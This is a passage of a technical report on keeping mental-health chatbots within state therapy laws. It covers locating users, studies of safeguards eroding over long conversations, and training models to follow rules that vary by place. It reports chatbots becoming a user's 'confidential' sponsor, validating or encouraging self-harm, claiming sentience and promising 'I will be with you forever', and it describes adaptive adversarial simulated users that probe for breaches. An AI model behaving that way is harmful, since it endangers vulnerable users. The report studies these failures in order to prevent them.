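- Basis: section 20(a) of the Illinois Act, "diagnose". Interpretation, approved by a named lawyer.
- Forbidden: telling a user that he has social anxiety disorder.
- Allowed: explaining how doctors distinguish shyness from social anxiety disorder, without saying which one he has.
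- Borderline: "What you describe is typical of social anxiety disorder." Treat as forbidden, because most users would take it as a diagnosis.

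## Finding out which place's rules apply

A rule such as IL-5, which forbids telling an Illinois user that he has social anxiety disorder, works only if the system can tell when Illinois law applies. The system can only estimate this, and the Act is somewhat unclear about what to estimate.

### Home, whereabouts or market

The Illinois General Assembly prohibited offering therapy "to the public in this State" without defining that public. The law firm HeplerBroom advises that the Act covers every provider serving Illinois residents, wherever the provider is. On that reading, the Illinois rules still cover a Chicago woman on holiday in Indiana. If physical presence is the test, they stop covering her when she leaves Illinois, and they cover a visitor from Indianapolis while he is in Chicago. A court might also ask only where the company makes its product available, in which case a traveller's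 location hardly matters.

The Utah Code (2025) avoids the problem by defining a "Utah user" as an individual "located in the state at the time the individual accesses or uses" the chatbot. The Illinois regulator has given no comparable guidance. It told CNN that it would review complaints case by case and that companies should consult their lawyers. Section 20(a) makes no exception for a provider that mistakes a user's state, although the Department could allow for an honest mistake when it sets the penalty. The cautious course is to apply the Illinois rules to anyone who lives in Illinois or is there now.

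### What the system can observe

Every message reaches the chatbot from an IP address, the number other computers use to send data back. Companies sell databases that match blocks of these addresses to places, and they identify countries much more accurately than states. The vendor MaxMind's *Geolocation accuracy* estimates that its products identify the right country 99.8% of the time and the right US state around 80% of the time. MaxMind's *IP geolocation accuracy* gives a range of 55% to 80% for states and provinces, depending on the country. *A Study of Geolocation Databases* (2010) cites a much higher state-level accuracy of 97.2% to 98.2% for one vendor, though far fewer people went online by phone then.

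Independent tests support the lower figures. In *A deep dive into the accuracy of IP Geolocation Databases*, Callejo, Gramaglia and colleagues (2021) compared two commercial databases with more than two billion satellite positions from phones in Spain, France and Great Britain. The databases put at least a third of the samples in the wrong large region, such as a Spanish autonomous community, and were wrong roughly half the time on mobile connections. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) tested four databases and found median errors of 3 to 16 km on fixed lines but 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. Errors that large can put a user in the wrong state, since central Chicago is less than 30 km from the Indiana border. Much of their mobile data came from schools in poorer countries, so American phones may do better, but mobile carriers everywhere share blocks of addresses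 among people who are far apart, which is the main cause of the errors. A better database may not help, since one vendor's paid product had the same median error on mobile networks as its free one.

Location errors have already locked people out of a service. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked access from Mississippi because of a state law on age checks. Dataconomy (2025) reported that some users elsewhere also lost access because their phone companies routed traffic through servers in Mississippi. A virtual private network (VPN), which passes traffic through another computer, can make a user appear to be in any state where it has a server.

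Some MaxMind products give a percentage confidence for their guess of a user's state, so a developer can separate good guesses from poor ones. The developer should first check those percentages against users whose state is known. Nabi and colleagues found that 51% of true positions fell outside the margin of error stated in MaxMind's free database, though that margin is a distance, not a confidence in the state. Dreamwidth, a small blogging service, says that it knows its users' states only if they volunteer them and that it cannot afford a location database. A lookup is a moderate intrusion on users' privacy. It cannot identify a household, but it happens without their consent and usually without their noticing.

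A billing address is better evidence of where someone lives, which is what matters on HeplerBroom's reading. It can be wrong if a student's parents pay or the subscriber has moved, and many free users don't have one. Paying customers gave their address to buy a subscription, so a developer that also uses it to decide how a chatbot talks about depression should tell them and pass on only the state.

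Device location is the best evidence of where a phone currently is, but it doesn't show where the owner lives. It also requires permission, which many people never give. In the advertising data that Callejo and colleagues examined, 18% of requests included a satellite position, while 52% included a database estimate. Device location is also the most intrusive signal, because coordinates can show that a user is in a psychiatric clinic. An app can reduce the intrusion by working out on the phone which state the user is in and sending only that.

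Users can also say where they are. *Completeness and Reliability of Location Data Collected on the Web* compared the ZIP codes that 226 survey participants gave with the homes they marked on a map. The two matched for 83% of participants, and most of the others marked a home in a neighboring ZIP code, an error that would rarely change the state. The comparison did not test whether participants were honest. Users who state their location share only what they choose to, but asking for it can frighten someone who has just written about wanting to die and now wonders whether the police are coming.

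### Language as a guess at the country

A model that isn't given a location may infer one from the user's language. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested this with 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures". They removed every country name, statute and agency, and wrote each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese. Four models from American developers and three from Chinese developers produced 2,520 replies under three conditions: no system prompt, an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. One bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written a reply, labelled each by the country whose rules it mainly assumed. A second coder relabelled 150 replies, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.78.

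With no system prompt, about 24% of replies to English prompts assumed US rules, and about 51% of replies to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules. Most of the rest compared several countries or stayed general. An instruction to be helpful changed little. When the models had to give one answer, the shares rose to 74.5% for English prompts and 53.3% for Chinese prompts. All seven models leaned the same way under all three conditions, so the developer's nationality does not explain the pattern.

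The audit does not isolate language as the cause, because the translated prompts also differ in wording and the companies may add hidden instructions that vary by language. It also cannot separate the effects of training text from those of human feedback. The prompts were bare phrases, whereas a real user might have mentioned the Chicago winter six turns earlier. Most importantly for the Illinois problem, the audit tested countries, not US states. Correctly assuming American rules for an English speaker does not help a model tell Illinois from Indiana, and a user who writes in Polish could be in either. A chatbot should therefore ignore language when choosing a state. The audit also gives a reason to avoid system prompts that demand a single decisive answer, since these pushed models to pick a country without any new evidence about the user.

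Even when a model knows which state applies, it may recall another state's rule. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two models for three Medicaid income limits in every state and the District of Columbia, naming the place each time. In two separate runs, GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current figure for 25 of the 153 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10. To be cautious, Feng excluded any figure that the named state had itself used since 2018. The models had no documents to consult and little or no room to reason, and the results may not carry over to rules about therapy, which aren't numbers. Still, a developer should give the model the text of the local rule rather than rely on its memory.

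### Guessing, asking or applying the stricter rule

Suppose a developer forbids treatment plans in Illinois and allows them in the five states that border it. None of the five appears on the April 2026 map of enacted therapy chatbot laws in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026), and the later laws are in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont, which don't border Illinois. In one month, 10,000 users in Illinois and 20,000 in the neighbouring states ask for a treatment plan. The model always follows the rule it receives.

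The network lookup misplaces 20% of users, based on MaxMind's 80% accuracy figure. The remaining figures are assumptions. The lookup always places misplaced users in another of these six states. It places all misplaced Illinois users in a neighbouring state, and half of the misplaced users from neighbouring states in Illinois. It reports high confidence for 60% of users and is wrong about 4% of those. If the developer asks users which state they are in, 90% answer, and 2% of the answers are wrong. Half of the wrong answers from users in neighbouring states name Illinois. Anyone who doesn't answer gets the Illinois rule.

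| Approach | Crossings in Illinois | Plans withheld needlessly elsewhere | Users asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every lookup | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Ask everyone | 180 | 2,180 | 30,000 |
| Apply the Illinois rule when the lookup is unsure | 240 | 8,240 | 0 |
| Ask only when the lookup is unsure | 312 | 1,112 | 12,000 |
| Apply the Illinois rule to everyone | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |

If each crossing counted as one violation, the developer's theoretical maximum penalty for a month of trusting every lookup would be $20 million. Asking only when the lookup result is uncertain gives the best balance here, with few crossings and the least over-restriction. The result depends on honest answers, but asking everyone causes fewer crossings than trusting every lookup until about 22% of the answers are wrong.

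The choice also depends on how much worse a crossing is than a needless refusal. Let *p* be the probability that a user is in Illinois, *C* the cost of a crossing and *R* the cost of withholding a plan that the law allows. The stricter rule costs less on average when

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R* ÷ (*C* + *R*).

Of the users whom the lookup places in a neighbouring state, 10% are actually in Illinois. A developer that considers crossing the legal line four times as bad as a needless refusal would accept up to a 20% chance that the user is in Illinois, so it would trust the lookup. A developer that considers it nineteen times as bad would accept only a 5% chance, so it would apply the Illinois rule or ask the user where they are. When the lookup is confident, only 2% of these users are in Illinois, so both developers can accept the result.

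These averages don't show which users the errors affect. Lookups will be uncertain most often for people on mobile networks and near state borders, so someone in Hammond, Indiana, may lose permitted help every time she opens the app. The Internet Society notes that location errors most affect people who have only mobile internet. For these users, it is better for the chatbot to ask where they are than to restrict its help automatically.

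Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location or state the scope of its answer, but they warn that frequent questions add friction. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant without heating who names no place. It counts a refusal as a failure, along with any reply that gives one legal deadline as if it applied everywhere, and accepts a reply explaining that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction. That explanation helps a tenant who wants to know the law, but a woman who wants help with her mornings has no use for an account of how therapy law varies. The system needs to know which state she is in before it chooses a reply.

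The best time to ask users where they are is at sign-up, when the question is routine and they have no reason to give a misleading answer. If the system doesn't ask then, it can wait until a request involves one of the few acts for which it needs to know the local rules.

### When the user moves during the conversation

Ash applied its Illinois block when people tried to set up a profile, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). A check only at sign-up would miss someone who signs up in Indiana and then travels to Chicago, so the system should look up the network address again during long conversations and check for mentions of a move.

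When a user's statement brings in a stricter rule, the system can apply that rule immediately. If a man from Indianapolis writes at turn 12 that he has just arrived in Chicago, the Illinois rules should govern the next reply, even if his phone's network address still points to Indiana. If the system has misunderstood him, he goes without a treatment plan for a while. A statement that would bring in a looser rule needs support from evidence the user didn't type, such as a new, high-confidence lookup of the network address with no sign of a VPN, or a device location the user agrees to share.

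Suppose instead that a woman with a Chicago billing address writes at turn 12 that she is travelling to Indianapolis for work. The system keeps applying the Illinois rules, because she may still be in Illinois. At turn 15 she says that she has arrived, and a new lookup places her in Indianapolis with high confidence. If the developer's lawyers have decided that the user's physical location determines which rules apply, the system can now switch to the Indiana rules. If they think residence may also count, it should keep the Illinois rules for the whole trip.

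A user's claim about her location most needs support just after a refusal. A user who asks for a treatment plan, doesn't get one and then writes "I'm actually in Indiana" may well be telling the truth, but she now has a reason to say so even if it's false. Researchers who recruit people online face a similar problem. In *Methods for Authenticating Participants in Fully Web-Based Mobile App Trials*, a program compared the state in each participant's mailing address with the state of the network address and treated a mismatch as a possible sign of fraud. *Fraud Detection Protocol for Web-Based Research* used location to help detect fraud but never treated it as sufficient proof, because a VPN can hide where someone is. A chatbot can likewise compare the state a user gives with the state of her network address, using the result only to choose a rule and not to accuse her of anything. Repeating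 the lookup a minute later adds no evidence.

The system also has to interpret what the user says about location correctly. "My sister's in Indiana", "I'll be in Indiana on Friday" and "what would you tell me if I lived in Indiana?" all mention the state, but none of them means the user is there now.

Earlier replies remain in the conversation after the rules change. If the man from Indianapolis received a treatment plan at turn 8 and asks in Chicago for harder exercises in the plan's second week, the new reply would continue the treatment, so the Illinois rule should apply to it. If someone drives into Utah at turn 12, the chatbot can no longer give the advance AI notice that Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025) calls for, which is another reason to give it to everyone at the start. To answer a later complaint, the developer should record the time of each turn, the state it assumed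 and the type of signal it used to choose that state. It can then delete the coordinates.

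## How boundaries give way in long conversations

Even when the system has picked the right state's rule, a model that follows the rule at turn 3 may break it at turn 15. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happens or how soon.

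### Fifty simulated patients

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, measured both. They used simulated users, language models that play a user so that researchers can run many long conversations. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 50 patient profiles, each with a life story, a psychological weak point, a plan for 20 turns and a list of replies that would count as a breach. A breach is a reply that fails a study's own criteria, which may be clinical or ethical and need not match any law. GPT-5.2 then played each patient in conversations with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. It also served as the judge model, which scores replies against written criteria. Each conversation ended at the first breach or after 20 turns.

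The criteria covered six kinds of reply: promising certainty ("You will definitely be fine"), taking on a professional's role, posing as the user's main or only support, confirming a harmful belief, condoning self-harm, and giving direct medical advice.

The patients applied pressure in two ways. Under the fixed script, they chatted about everyday life in turns 1 to 6, made small requests that stretched the chatbot's role in turns 7 to 12, and used time pressure and forced choices from turn 13. In the adaptive version, GPT-5.2 also acted as a planner, checking each reply for signs of softening and directing the patient to press harder where it found them. The fixed script is closer to the behaviour of a user who drifts unintentionally, although it also pushes towards a breach.

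One patient was a 29-year-old father in a rural area who had recently stopped drinking and distrusted the health system. He wanted the chatbot to be his private sponsor. Under adaptive pressure, Gemini agreed to be a "consistent partner" and to make their check-ins "nightly, strict, and confidential", though it admitted that it could not message him first or notice a missed check-in.

The two kinds of pressure led to almost the same share of breached conversations, 87.3% and 88%, but the mean time to breach, the turn at which the first breach occurs, fell from 9.21 to 4.64. The "if constant" columns below show what the mean would be if the risk were the same at every turn.

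| Model | Breached, fixed script | Mean turn | If constant | Breached, adaptive user | Mean turn | If constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 5.2 | 88% | 3.64 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.25 | 7.2 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.69 | 8.1 | 88% | 4.02 | 7.2 |
| All three | 87.3% | 9.21 | 7.3 | 88% | 4.64 | 7.2 |

Adaptive pressure made the first breach come earlier in all three models, by 3.5 turns for Gemini and 5.5 for DeepSeek, and none of the three differences is likely to be due to chance. It raised Grok's breach rate by ten percentage points but lowered DeepSeek's by ten. The mean turns to first breach exclude conversations that never had one. Counting each of those as 20 turns would raise the overall means to about 10.6 and 6.5.

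### What the timing implies

If the risk of a breach is *p* at every turn, the chance of at least one breach in 20 turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. For this to equal 87.3%, *p* must be about 9.8%. Among conversations with a breach, the mean turn of the first one would then be

1/*p* − 20(1 − *p*)^20 ÷ [1 − (1 − *p*)^20] ≈ 10.2 − 2.9 = 7.3

If the risk of a breach were constant, the mean breach turn would be well below the midpoint of 10.5 because most breaches would happen early. About 9.8% of all conversations would end at turn 1 and only 3.5% at turn 11, since most would already be over by then. Under the fixed script, the observed mean was 9.21, about two turns later than expected under a constant risk, so the risk must have been lower at the start and higher later. Under adaptive pressure, the observed mean was 4.64, well below the predicted 7.2, which suggests a high risk in the first few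 turns.

Most of the rise in risk under the fixed script comes from DeepSeek, one of the three pooled models. Its breaches came almost four turns later on average than a constant risk predicts. Grok's came only 0.6 turns later, which could easily be chance with 39 breached conversations. But differences between models cannot explain the late overall mean. If each model had its own constant risk, the pooled mean would be turn 6.8, even earlier than the 7.3 predicted by one shared risk, because the riskier conversations end first.

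For the adaptive user, the same effect means that the early mean of 4.64 doesn't prove models are weakest in the opening turns. Suppose 89% of patients had a constant 21% chance per turn of causing a breach and the other 11% never caused one. The overall breach rate and the mean time to breach would be close to what Cheng and colleagues found, even though the risk never changed within any conversation.

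A rising risk of failure also doesn't prove that the model weakened. The script's requests get harder as it goes on, so a model that was equally careful throughout would still fail more often at turn 15 than at turn 1. A clean test would be to send the turn-15 request at turn 1 of a new conversation and compare the replies. Cheng and colleagues came close to this in their pilot work, where models tended to refuse an extreme request made at the start. That suggests the earlier conversation does matter, but they gave no figures.

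### How many breaches would be crossings

Promises of certainty made up 56.5% of breaches under the fixed script and 48.5% with the adaptive user. Such promises can do clinical harm. A person with panic disorder who hears that she will definitely be fine feels better for a while, but becomes less able to tolerate uncertainty and asks again. No therapy statute mentions these promises. Under the operational policy for the four states, most such replies would count as sympathy, which all four allow. Telling a user that his chest pain is definitely just anxiety is a borderline case because it comes close to a diagnosis.

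Taking on a professional's role accounted for 20.5% of breaches and is the category that overlaps most with the law. A chatbot that agrees to be someone's therapist crosses the legal line in Illinois and probably in Nevada, but the study also counted agreeing to be a sponsor or case manager. The father's nightly check-ins are a promise of continuing care, which the policy lists as uncertain in Illinois. Encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot accounted for another 12.1%, and therapy laws do not directly address that either.

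The other three kinds together make up the remaining 15% or so. They include direct medical advice, which was usually below 15% for any one type of patient. Even if all of these and all the role-taking crossed the legal line, they would amount to roughly a third of breaches. The true share is probably much smaller, so the 87.3% does not measure the rate of illegal replies.

The study could also have missed crossings. Each conversation stopped at the first breach, so if a model promised certainty at turn 8, the study could not show whether it would have written a treatment plan at turn 14. Medical advice was rarely the first breach, but it may be more common in conversations that continue. A developer testing for crossings should let the conversation continue after other kinds of failure.

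There are further reasons not to rely on the exact figures. All three models are now old. GPT-5.2 wrote the profiles, played the patients, planned the pressure and judged the replies, so any error in its standard for a proper boundary would affect every stage. The researchers checked logs from 20 randomly chosen patients by hand but did not report how often they agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments. Breaches were also more common in Chinese than in English, which matters to a developer that tests only in English.

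### A larger audit with clinicians

The SIM-VAIL auditing framework covers more models and lets a conversation recover. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine models, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and was told to stay in character while trying to elicit a safety failure. Judge models scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of mental health risk.

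Scores for concerning behaviour rose as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. The judge scored each exchange separately, so longer transcripts did not cause the rise. However, this method can miss harm that only a series of replies reveals, such as the eight evenings of exercises in Springfield. The conversations fell into four groups: the risk stayed low in one, climbed gradually in another, was high from soon after the first turn in a third, and rose and then fell in the fourth. Cheng and colleagues could not have observed the fourth pattern because they stopped at the first breach.

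To check the judge, the researchers asked 27 doctors to rate 375 of the exchanges, for a total of 488 ratings. The judge's ratings correlated with a single doctor's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement on which replies were worse. The correlation between two doctors who rated the same exchange was only 0.41, so the judge predicted a doctor's rating about as well as another doctor would have. If the doctors' disagreements were random, even a perfect judge would correlate with a single doctor at no more than about 0.64, the square root of 0.41.

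This supports using the judge to compare averages across hundreds of conversations, but not trusting its score for a single reply, as a developer would have to do to block or permit replies one at a time. The doctors were also not clearly specialists, since six were general practitioners or family physicians and 17 did not disclose a specialty. A psychiatrist who rated whole conversations agreed with the judge more closely, but he was a co-author and had helped design the study. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports disagreement among experts, with psychiatrists and psychologists agreeing 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. None of these experts was asked whether a reply was legal, so even a judge that matched them perfectly would need separate testing against an operational policy.

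### What real conversations add

Unlike simulated patients, most real users don't have a plan. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. The logs showed delusional thinking, and the people or their families had reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious.

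The chatbots often matched the user's tone. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The researchers confirmed by hand that users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. When users expressed such thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in only 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

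The logs contained 4,761 conversations with a median of only 14 messages, or about seven turns, but some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months. A check that restarts with each conversation would miss much of these users' history with the chatbot.

The study can't establish how common these spirals are, because it included only people who reported harm and whose logs showed delusions. It has no comparison group of equally heavy users who came to no harm. Its results are correlations, so romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people who are already deeply involved may both write romantic messages and stay longer. The labels are also imperfect, with a kappa of 0.57 between the labelling model and the human majority overall, but only 0.08 for whether a chatbot misrepresented its abilities. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model. One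 code covered users who said they had a mental disorder, but none covered chatbots that diagnosed users or wrote treatment plans, so the study doesn't estimate how often a supportive conversation turns into therapy.

### Agreement with the user

One explanation for drift is that models tend to go along with whatever the user has just written. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that training rewards supportive replies, which then reinforce the thinking that keeps some users ill. If this were the only cause, a model's replies could drift even though the model itself stayed the same, because the user would ask for slightly more each time and the model would agree.

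To test the effect of the user's words directly, they found the first reply in each of 518 conversations that scored 7 or more for concerning behaviour, rewrote the user message just before it in a calmer tone, and had the model answer again. The new replies scored much lower than replies to the original message. This confirms, as one would expect, that a bad reply depends heavily on the message it answers.

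*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) offers smaller but more specific support. It tested three small mental health chatbots, which gave suitable crisis resources in 85% to 92% of cases when a user asked directly about suicide. In longer simulated conversations, the most common failure (19 of 67) was repeated validation without any attempt to question the user's thinking or help them cope. In one example, a user wrote at turn 5 that everyone would be better off without her, and the chatbot told her it was understandable to feel that way. Each reply in such a series sounds kind and might legally pass as sympathy, so a model can drift far from good clinical practice without crossing the legal line.

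### Consistency with earlier replies

Each of the model's replies becomes part of the text it uses to write the next one. If it has acted like a therapist for six turns, the most natural continuation may be to keep doing so.

Research on ordinary tasks suggests that early mistakes persist. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces, and models that went wrong did not recover. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute that the drop reflects a loss of ability, and attribute it to models misunderstanding what users mean. On their account, a model that decides at turn 4 that a user wants treatment might keep treating her because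 it has misunderstood her, even if it can follow the rule.

Neither result isolates the effect of the model's own words. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated it by replacing every earlier reply in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged", keeping the user's messages the same, and having the model write its last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this small average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change fixed 51% of the failures and turned 15% of the successes into failures. It helped a lot where the model had to call software functions and did harm where the model had to write code. Replacements as long as the original replies worked equally well, so shortening the conversation was not the reason.

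The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replacements changed nothing, and the replies that mattered were not especially recent. Some of the improvements were probably due to chance, since repeating the most influential replacements gave a different kind of result at least once in 17 of 60 cases. The tasks included mathematics and database queries, and none involved a distressed person.

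For mental health, the closest evidence is a second experiment by Weilnhammer and colleagues, who replaced the first concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The next reply was less concerning than in the original version, and the difference lasted for the five turns they followed. Because the simulated user wrote new messages in response to the safer reply, part of the benefit may have come from a calmer user. Either way, correcting one reply early seems to make later ones safer, which gives developers a reason to intervene at the first sign of drift rather than wait for the chatbot to cross the legal line.

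### Moving away from the assistant character

A language model can write as many different characters, and developers train it to write as a helpful assistant. Emotional conversations may draw it out of that character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for this shift inside three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the normal assistant to get a direction they call the assistant axis. A reply's position along this axis measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

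Researchers ran 100 simulated conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant persona in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability were among those that moved the models furthest.

However, the model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, and did not slide steadily. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. That message depends on the earlier conversation, but the result still fits the first explanation, agreement with the user, better than the idea of a character that gradually wears out. It also suggests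 that drift can be reversed. In one case study, a series of practical questions brought Qwen back to its normal range.

Distance from the assistant was moderately correlated with harmful replies, and the researchers tried to limit it by a method called activation capping. At chosen layers of the model they replaced the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where *v* is the assistant axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If *v* has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3 and brings the model back to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. In one conversation with an increasingly isolated user, the unmodified Qwen promised "I will be with you forever". With capping it remained supportive but suggested contact with other people. In tests with prompts designed to elicit harmful characters, capping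 cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

Capping might prevent that promise, but it may do little about treatment plans. Requests for clearly defined tasks and practical instructions kept the models close to the assistant end of the axis, and "write me an eight-week plan" is that kind of request. When the researchers pushed two models that had not yet had assistant training towards that end, the models more often described their job as a supportive profession, including therapist. A helpful assistant gives people what they ask for, so a model can stay fully in character and still break Illinois law unless the character includes following the rule.

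Lu and colleagues tested only models whose internals they could inspect, and none was among the most capable. They used no system prompt in the drift conversations, so the fading influence of a system prompt, another possible cause of drift, could not have contributed.

### What newer models have changed

Newer models are generally better, but the improvement is uneven. In the SIM-VAIL audit, newer versions scored lower for concerning behaviour than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Grok 4 scored worst of the nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a nearly perfect average of 1.02, against 3.02 for GPT-5, the next best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users, and another Claude model judged the conversations. When GPT-5 took both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9, still the lowest in the audit.

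The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, which Li and colleagues tested on tasks, not emotional support. Both still did worse when instructions came in pieces. Luna's score fell by 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, a smaller drop than GPT-4o's 0.193.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported progress on the problem it had described that August, estimating that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI did not specify in the announcement whether this meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of failing, 64% of 20-turn conversations would contain at least one failure.

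In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It did not give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. These could help with relationships spread over many short conversations, like those in the chat logs. So far they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A Chicago user's request for a treatment plan at turn 20 fits none of those categories, so a model could improve greatly on all of them and still write the plan.

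## Training a model to apply a rule that changes with place

A developer could stop the assistant from writing the eight-week plan at turn 20 by training the model never to write treatment plans. The model would then follow the law in Chicago, but it would also refuse to write these plans in Indianapolis, where the law permits them. This is because training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its replies, and the same weights are used for every user in every state.

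### Which rules belong in the weights

A developer can get around this by training a separate model for each set of rules. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Compliance2LoRA* that *n* policies, each of which may or may not apply, can require 2^*n* models. The common core leaves four acts with local rules, so the developer would need up to 16 models if each act is either allowed or forbidden. That number is manageable, and only the combinations in force need a model. Upkeep is the bigger problem, because the developer has to retrain and retest a model whenever a legislature changes a marking. A user who drives from Indiana to Chicago at turn 12 also has to change models mid-conversation.

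Editing a local law into an existing model has gone badly. Nguyen, Pham and Sun (2025), in *AUTOLAW*, tried ten editing methods on a small Llama model, using scenarios about Singaporean rules such as the ban on eating on trains. Most of the methods severely damaged the model. The most successful one did well at recognising violations, but apparently because the edited model answered "Yes" to every scenario. A chatbot with the same fault would treat every sad message as a request for therapy.

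Earlier training can also override a rule that the developer supplies later. Pathmanathan and Huang built a small network that takes in the policies in force and generates an adapter, a compact set of adjustments to a fixed model. With every policy switched on, 97.6% of the larger test model's replies were safe, compared with 93.6% when the policies were in the prompt. The adapter also cut the average query from about 2,080 tokens (word fragments) to 577. But when the researchers switched off certain policies, including the one on violence, the model stayed about as safe, because its original training had already taught it to refuse such requests. Similarly, a model that has learned to refuse every diagnosis may keep refusing in a state whose rule allows one.

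Permanent training suits the common core, such as never claiming to be a therapist. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes one method. A teacher model receives the written policy, and a student model writes a reply without it. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's, so that the student learns to behave as though the policy were in its prompt. For the four local acts, the developer instead needs a model whose reply changes when the rule in the prompt changes.

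### Pairing one request with opposite rules

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at this. In its method, CoSA, the system prompt contains a "safety config", a plain-language description of what the model may and may not produce. The researchers matched each training request with four configs, some allowing the requested content and some forbidding it. Other models wrote a range of replies, and a judge model gave each an error score, with a small penalty for risky content that the config allowed, a medium one for not answering, and a large one for forbidden content.

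Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the better replies. In preference training, it saw a better and a worse reply to the same request and learned to make the better one more likely. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model show what each stage contributed:

| Method | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Config and five examples in the prompt, no new training | 28.6% | 1.8% |
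| Imitation only | 47.5% | 17.2% |
| Imitation, then preference training | 52.0% | 5.2% |

The untrained model rarely broke a rule but was often unhelpful. Imitation training made it more helpful both when the rules permitted help and when they prohibited it. It needed training on the comparisons to learn to withhold prohibited help. The model is old and each test had only one turn, but the design adapts easily to therapy law.

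The adapted version is a flip pair, two identical conversations whose correct replies differ because different laws apply. The Chicago conversation appears once with the Illinois rule and once with the Indiana rule that the developer has adopted. At turn 20, the correct Illinois reply declines to diagnose the user or write the plan, explains how professionals treat depression, offers a standard exercise and helps her find someone to see. The correct Indiana reply can include the plan. Because the user's messages are the same in both, the model cannot get both replies right by reacting to her distress. A model that ignores the rule will usually get one right, so the developer should give credit only when both are correct.

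Flip pairs alone might teach the model to reply more coldly whenever the word "Illinois" appears. The training set therefore also needs control pairs, in which the correct reply stays the same when the state changes. For example, if the woman writes that she has stopped answering friends, the model should respond with the same sympathy in both states.

The prompt also has to contain the right rule. When Nguyen and colleagues gave models retrieved regulations, one model did worse than without them. In their example, a scenario about misconduct on the metro came with rules about alcohol, so the model could conclude that nobody had broken the law because nobody had been drinking. Some training examples should therefore pair a request with a rule that does not cover it, and give a correct reply that falls back on the common core.

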